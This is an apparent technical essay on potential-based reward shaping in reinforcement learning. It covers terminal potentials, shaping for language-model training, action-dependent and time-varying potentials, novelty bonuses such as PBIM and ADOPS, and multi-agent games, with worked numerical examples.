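A step limit, which is sometimes part of the task, can end an episode in any state. Suppose γ = 1 and a robot has enough battery for ten moves. It can stop immediately for a reward of 0.2, or walk towards a goal twelve moves away. The potential starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each move towards the goal.

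If the last state keeps its potential, walking earns 1 in shaping rewards, so the robot sets off for a goal it can't reach. If the last state has a potential of 0 instead, the tenth move cancels the 0.9 earned by the first nine. Walking is then worth 0, and the robot stops at once, as it should.

The same square now has its usual potential on the third move and a potential of 0 on the tenth. Grześ allows this because the rule applies to the state in which a particular trajectory ends. Other trajectories that pass through that state can still use its original potential.

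In other tasks, the step limit exists only to restart training, and the task itself would otherwise continue. Among recent implementations, Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the cut-off, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep it. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the end term is at most about 4% of the largest absolute potential, so the gap between two policies' returns can change by at most about 8% of that potential. With a limit of 20 steps, the end term could be as much as about 82% of it, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

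The correct choice depends on how the learning algorithm treats the time after the cut-off. If it counts no further reward, the final potential should be zero. But many algorithms "bootstrap", meaning they add their own estimate of the last state's value, as if the episode continued. In the shaped task, the correct estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). After discounting, the −Φ(s_T) cancels the end term, so the designer should keep the potential. If the designer sets it to zero instead, a bootstrapping algorithm subtracts a potential that the agent never received, which penalises the agent for being close to the goal when time runs out.

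### When the end term is useful

A planner that looks only a few moves ahead ignores rewards beyond its horizon. The end term can help here, because a potential close to the true value of the last state estimates those missing rewards. Setting that potential to zero would remove the estimate. Grześ cites a proof by Eck and colleagues that planning with nonzero final potentials preserves the best policy only in the limit, as the horizon grows.

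The same idea applies to R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and assumes that every poorly explored state has the highest possible value. Its planned trajectories end at these states. If the states all have a potential of zero, shaping has no effect on where the algorithm explores. Grześ proves that poorly explored states can have any non-negative potential and R-max will remain optimistic, as long as the task's known end states have a potential of zero. An earlier analysis had required every state's potential to be at least as high as its true value. Under the weaker condition, a designer can give higher potentials to the poorly explored states that look more promising.

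### Tasks that never revisit a state

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, every token leads to a new state, so the transition graph is a tree and has no cycles.

Every shaping reward therefore passes the cycle test. It also has the potential form, because only one path leads to each partial response. Since neither condition rules anything out, policy invariance depends on the end of the episode, where all complete responses to the same prompt must have the same total of F.

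Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for each use of a search tool. A wrong answer after eleven searches then earns 1.1, more than a correct answer with no searches. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, warns that rewarding particular patterns of action can change which policy is best.

A safe alternative uses an estimate of the chance of success as the potential and sets the potential to zero when the episode ends. In this example, the estimate is 0.5 for the prompt and changes once before the model answers.

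| Estimate before answering | Result | Shaping reward for the change | Last reward, including the task's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Correct | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | Correct | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Every correct response earns 0.5 and every wrong one earns −0.5, whatever the estimates were along the way.

Such shaping can help only if the training algorithm uses the separate rewards. Some versions of GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, compare each response's total reward with the totals of other responses to the same prompt. Safe shaping adds the same amount to every total, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If shaping changes the result in this setup, the end condition must have failed.

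### Step and turn rewards for language models

In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions using a search tool. Each turn consists of reasoning and a tool call, and its reward is the increase in the log-likelihood that a second model, the teacher, assigns to the correct answer. If a turn raises the teacher's probability for that answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

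Xie and colleagues tested the method on seven question-answering benchmarks with the model Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct. Its average share of exactly matching answers was 11.8% higher than PPO's in relative terms, and its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 13.6% higher.

The paper describes its method as policy-invariant. In an undiscounted task, this requires the potential to have the same value at the end of every episode. Otherwise, an agent that leaves the teacher at 0.4 gets 1.39 more reward than one that leaves it at 0.1, whether or not its own answer is right. The benchmark gains can't show that the method is policy-invariant, since a bonus for finding good evidence might improve the answers even without invariance.

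The end term clearly remains in a similar method, *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes the reward for each turn except the last as the change in the model's own probability of the correct answer. The last turn receives only the task reward. Without discounting or rescaling, these changes add up to the probability just before the last turn minus the probability at the start, and no later reward cancels the first of these terms.

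This can change which policy looks better. Suppose one policy answers correctly 60% of the time and has an average probability of 0.5 before its last turn. The other answers correctly 55% of the time but has an average probability of 0.7. Apart from the starting term, which they share, the first earns 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and the second earns 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.25. Subtracting the final probability from the last reward would restore the correct order.

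*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for the quality of a model's reasoning as the potential. The prompt has a score of 0, so the shaping rewards for a whole response add up to the score of the finished response, which is the end term. The paper presents this as a case of policy invariance, but if training adds this sum to a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, two correct responses with scores of 0.3 and 0.8 no longer get the same total reward. Correct responses still get more reward than wrong ones if the scores differ by less than 1, so the weak form of invariance holds for single responses, but the strong form does not.

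*Tev* (2026) keeps the end term to give an agent credit for partial progress on a long task. The potential measures progress and equals 1 only if the agent passes the final check. Any run that passes therefore earns more than any run that fails, but a policy that passes more often can still earn less on average. If all runs start at a potential of 0, a policy that passes half the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.5, while a policy that always gets 90% of the way and never passes averages 0.9. If no policy can pass every time, a policy of the second kind may be optimal in the shaped task.

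Other recent papers state the end condition explicitly. *HarnessMDP* sets the final potential to zero in its theorem, although its experiments use no shaping. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also requires this, and requires the shaping rewards to use the same discount factor as the return. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model's estimates of response length as the potential. With a final potential of zero, these estimates give feedback on each token without favouring short responses, whereas a direct length penalty changes the task.

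Stating the condition doesn't guarantee the training process satisfies it. *TACO* (2026) checks the model's answer before and after a tool call and rewards the call by how much the answer improved. Its theorem assumes a terminal potential of zero and separate rewards for each step. In practice, the method applies the reward to whole trajectories and rescales it within groups, so the paper calls the theorem a "soundness argument" and claims no guarantee for the full method.

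## Can the potential depend on actions, time or history?

So far the potential has depended only on the state, but designers often want to give other kinds of help, such as advice about actions, hints that change during training, or bonuses for visiting new places. Adding to the state whatever else the potential depends on covers all of these cases. The potential is then an ordinary function on a larger transition graph, where the telescoping identity still holds. But the larger graph has fewer cycles, so the cycle condition rules out less, and policy invariance depends more on where trajectories start and end.

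### Advice about actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Their "look-ahead advice" is

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The points of the larger graph are pairs of a state and an action. Along an endless trajectory that starts with the pair (s, a), the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a). With a state potential, the agent couldn't influence this total because it doesn't choose its starting state. Here it chooses the action, which is half of the starting pair.

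For any fixed policy, the action values in the shaped task are therefore

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

The shift differs between actions, so it can change which action has the highest Q'. The agent has to undo it by choosing the action with the highest Q' + Φ.

Take the ring with γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 5. Suppose the designer encourages the exit by assigning a potential of 6 to exiting from C and 0 to every other state-action pair.

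| Move from C | Q∗ | Φ | Q∗ − Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Another lap | 3.645 | 0 | 3.645 |

An agent that compares the values in the last column goes round again, against the advice to exit. It has no reason to stop later, since circling forever is worth 0 and leaving is worth −1. This happens because of when the shaping reward arrives. An agent that is about to exit receives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on the move from B to C, so that reward counts towards the value of the move from B. At C, the only shaping reward left is the −6. Adding Φ back restores the true values of 5 and 3.645.

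This correction suits agents that compare action values, but some algorithms adjust the policy directly. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) extends the advice to such algorithms and gives a convergence guarantee for one that trains a policy and a critic together. In tests on Mountain Car and a grid world where the agent can't tell some states apart, agents with advice learned faster and earned a higher average reward.

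### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can also change while the agent learns. As Bahrpeyma restates their result, the shaping reward for a move from s at step t to s' at step t + 1 is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s).

Each larger state now pairs an original state with a time. Time increases at every step, so no pair recurs and the larger graph has no cycles. A loop through the original states can therefore give a positive net shaping reward.

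In the ring with γ = 0.9, suppose all potentials start at 0. At step 3, the potentials of A, B and C rise to 10 and stay there, while G stays at 0. An agent that starts at A and makes a lap returns to A at step 3, just as the potential rises. It earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on that move, or 7.29 after discounting. If it keeps circling, it earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every later move.

| Route from A | First lap | Afterwards | Total |
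|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without completing a lap | – | – | 0 |
| One lap, then leave | 7.29 | −7.29 | 0 |
| Never leave | 7.29 | −7.29 | 0 |

The total is −Φ₀(A) = 0 in every row, so the profitable lap gives the agent no reason to prefer circling.

Even without cycles, a shaping reward can change which policy is optimal. Two routes of the same length between the same two states arrive at the same time, so their total shaping rewards must be equal. If u leads to w through either x or y, no potential, even one that changes over time, can produce a bonus for going through x alone.

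The potentials must also stay within fixed bounds over all states and times. Each of the two terms must use the potential from its own time step. If a program used Φₜ for both, the agent in the example would miss the reward of 9 but still lose 1 on every later move. Circling forever would then total −7.29, while leaving at once would still total 0.

This matters for algorithms that store past moves and train on them again. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored shaping rewards. If the algorithm recomputes only the arrival term with a newer potential, it breaks the cancellation. It can instead recompute both terms with the current potential, which gives ordinary potential-based shaping, but the shaped task then changes after each update.

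Wiewiora's result that shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values does not hold when the potential changes over time. Forbes and colleagues report that Devlin and Kudenko proved this too.

### Turning any bonus into a potential

A designer may know which actions to reward but not which potential would produce those rewards. Harutyunyan and colleagues give an example with γ = 1, where an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states. If both state-action pairs have a potential of 1, moving from one to the other gives a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0, so the action is not encouraged.

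Their method learns a suitable potential during training. Let R†(s, a) be the bonus the designer would like to pay. Alongside its usual action values, the agent learns a second set, Φ, for the reward −R†. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the desired bonus on average. Φ depends on the action, and also on time because it changes as the agent learns.

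The 2015 paper concluded that if Φ starts at 0, the agent can choose actions by Q' alone and still find the best policy. But once Φ has converged, the agent is in effect training on R + R†. If R† isn't potential-based, then by the 1999 theorem there is a task in which adding it changes the best policy.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) identified the error. The shaping rewards from the first state-action pair onwards add up to −Φ₀(s₀, a₀), which is 0. But from step t onwards they add up to −Φₜ(s, a), and by then Φ is no longer 0. The agent therefore has to add back the current potential, not the initial one.

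The counterexample is a 2 × 2 grid with γ = 0.3, where the only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A bad expert gives a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever earns a bonus on every second move, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not learn the shortest route, even with more random exploration. Agents that added back the current potential did learn it.

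The original experiments had used only good advice, so they couldn't reveal this problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the task of balancing a pole for up to 10,000 steps to compare several ways of rewarding pushes in the direction the pole leans. The table gives the average result over the last tenth of training across 50 runs.

| Training reward | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
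| Task reward only | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Bonus added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Bonus turned into a learned potential | 9,982 | 8,662 |

When Behboudian and colleagues gave the corrected method good advice on the small grid, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. With positive bonuses, Φ starts at 0 and becomes more and more negative for the advised actions. The agent adds back the latest value, which is lower than the one it used to shape earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the actions the expert recommended.

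They therefore proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no effect. PIES recovered from the bad expert on the small grid. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on the small grid, the 20 × 20 grid and the pole task. But Behboudian and colleagues set the speed of the decline to suit the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one on the small grid. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune the decline this way.

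### Bonuses for novelty

When a task's rewards are rare, designers often give agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One simple bonus is α/n for the n-th visit to a state, where α sets its size. Another method, random network distillation (RND), trains a neural network to predict the outputs of a second, random network and uses the prediction error as the bonus, since the error tends to be larger in unfamiliar states. Such bonuses can distract an agent from its task. In one experiment that Forbes and colleagues mention, an agent rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images.

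A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has done before, so the larger state is the whole history. The graph is then a tree, as it is for text from a language model, and policy invariance depends entirely on the end of the episode.

The 2024 method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays each bonus as usual and takes all of them back on the last move. In an episode of N moves with bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the last shaping reward is

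−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ).

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the delay. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the first three of four moves, the bonuses are worth 1.72 after discounting. The last move carries a penalty of 2.36, which is also 1.72 after discounting, so the total is 0.

The method assumes that no bonus depends on later actions. From step t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to minus their total before t. If the action at step t could still change an earlier bonus, it would change that total. The assumption excludes "empowerment", a bonus for states where the agent's future actions can have a large effect.

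A bonus can still help even if a later penalty cancels it, because the agent follows the bonuses long before it learns about the penalty. But if every bonus is positive, the last move brings a large penalty, and the agent may learn to avoid the states where episodes end, including the goal. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the amount deducted at the end averages zero.

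Forbes and colleagues tested both versions on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, and the agent used PPO with a memory. Each entry gives the number of training steps, in millions, needed to settle on a policy, followed by the average episode length afterwards.

| Training reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
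|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | never; 634.8 | never; 634.8 |
| Bonus, never repaid | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Bonus, repaid | 2.29; 37.1 | never; 635.9 | never; 634.7 |
| Bonus, repaid and normalised | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

With the two larger bonuses, the normalised version learned fastest and found the shortest routes. The unnormalised version did no better than no bonus, although both versions have the same guarantee. With the smallest bonus, the agent learned soonest when the bonus wasn't later taken back, but the agent with no bonus ended up with slightly shorter routes.

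They also tested RND in a task where an agent walks along a cliff to a goal. In ten runs, no agent reached the goal with either the plain bonus or the bonus with an unnormalised offset. Agents with the normalised offset did as well as those without a bonus. On a cliff 50 squares long, agents with the normalised offset received more reward than those without a bonus, but no method produced a consistently good policy.

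Another option is to carry the potential over from one episode to the next. Bahrpeyma describes a result of Lidayan and colleagues for potentials that depend on the agent's entire experience, never decrease, and have a fixed upper limit. An example is the share of rooms the agent has ever visited. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards in one episode add up to the rise in the potential during that episode. The potential can't keep rising by large amounts, so this total eventually becomes too small to matter much. This preserves near-optimality late in training, but not the exact set of optimal policies throughout.

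### Long episodes and a bonus that depends on actions

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a first-step bonus at the end of such an episode requires a penalty about 10¹⁹ times as large. Agents trained with PBIM almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored. Each version had only one run, but the size of the penalties explains the failure.

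Generalised reward matching, a generalisation of PBIM, can instead cancel each bonus after a fixed delay. Even with the best delay, a single step, agents scored significantly lower than with plain RND (p = 0.009 with normalisation and p = 0.031 without, from ten runs each). An adaptation of PIES gradually reduced the RND bonus to zero by the middle of training. Agents did well at first, then got worse as the bonus disappeared, and never recovered.

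Their own method is ADOPS, the value-based correction introduced earlier. Its exact rule uses V_E and Q_E, the values under the task reward alone, and V_I, the value of the bonuses. ADOPS first calculates the break-even bonus

T = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s').

With this bonus, action a is exactly as good as the policy's average, counting both kinds of reward. If the action is worse than average by task reward alone, ADOPS gives the smaller of F and T − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it gives the larger of F and T.

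In the ring with γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 5, suppose the bonus for moving from C back to A is 2. Circling forever from C is worth 2/0.271 = 7.38, more than the 5 from leaving. The ideal version of ADOPS uses the optimal values, so T = 5 − 3.645 = 1.355. It cuts the bonus to just below T, the same limit as before for a bonus on this move.

### Does ADOPS contradict the 1999 theorem?

The corrected bonus isn't potential-based, but leaving is still the best choice from C. Starting there, the bonus totals almost 5 for circling forever and 0 for leaving, so it isn't conservative.

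This is consistent with the theorem, which considers a fixed F and then chooses the task, because ADOPS calculates F from the values of a task already chosen. If we keep the corrected bonus fixed and lower the goal's reward to 0.5, circling is still worth almost 5, so the agent never leaves. If ADOPS recalculates the bonus for the new task, the limit drops to 0.1355 and leaving is best again.

The proof that ADOPS allows more than potentials do also relies on the task reward. Forbes and colleagues use the example F = R, which the ideal version of ADOPS leaves unchanged. A designer who had to choose F without knowing R couldn't use this example.

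The corrected bonus, like any bonus just below the limit, makes a bad policy almost as good as the best one. Circling forever is worth 5 − ε/0.271, with ε = 10⁻⁷ in the experiments, while leaving is worth 5.

The practical version doesn't have access to the optimal values, so it uses those of the agent's current policy. Suppose the agent currently always circles for the bonus of 2. Leaving is better than average for the task, so ADOPS raises the bonus for leaving to T = 0 − 5 + 7.38 = 2.38. Leaving is then worth 7.38, the same as circling. But if the agent already leaves, circling is strictly worse. The proof therefore assumes that training ends only in "stable" policies, which rules out continuing to circle in such a case. Forbes and colleagues consider this reasonable for any competent algorithm, since a little exploration should break the tie. The 1999 theorem doesn't need this assumption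 about the learner.

In the experiments, neural networks estimated the values. Because these estimates are poor early in training, one variant, ADOPES, phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs per method, ADOPES scored significantly higher than plain RND (p = 0.038). All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than PIES (p < 0.0001). These results show that the correction can help in one very hard game with one kind of bonus. They don't show whether the best policy stays the same, because testing that would require a task whose best policy is known.

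### Several agents

When several agents act in the same environment, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Lu and colleagues study stochastic games, in which the players' joint actions determine the next state and each player has its own reward. They give each player i its own potential, Φᵢ, which is zero at terminal states, and prove that the original and shaped games have the same Nash equilibria.

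If the other players' policies stay fixed, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the single-agent argument applies. Shaping shifts the value of each of player i's policies from state s by −Φᵢ(s), so player i's best responses don't change. This holds for every player, so the equilibria don't change either.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each can keep left or right. The first robot's action value is 4 if both keep left, 6 if both keep right and 0 if they choose different sides. A potential of 5 in this state lowers each value by 5, to −1, 1 and −5. Choosing the same side as the other robot is still better, by 4 if the other keeps left and by 6 if it keeps right.

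Potential-based shaping preserves the game's equilibria even if players have different potentials or some players have no shaping. According to Bahrpeyma, it also preserves them when the potentials change over time, provided both terms of the shaping reward use the correct versions of the potential.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will learn. With or without shaping, it is an equilibrium for both robots to keep left and another for both to keep right, although the second is better. Lu and colleagues suggest using a player's equilibrium values as its potential, as in the single-agent case. But the first robot's value in this state is 4 in one equilibrium and 6 in the other, so the designer would first have to choose which equilibrium to aim for.
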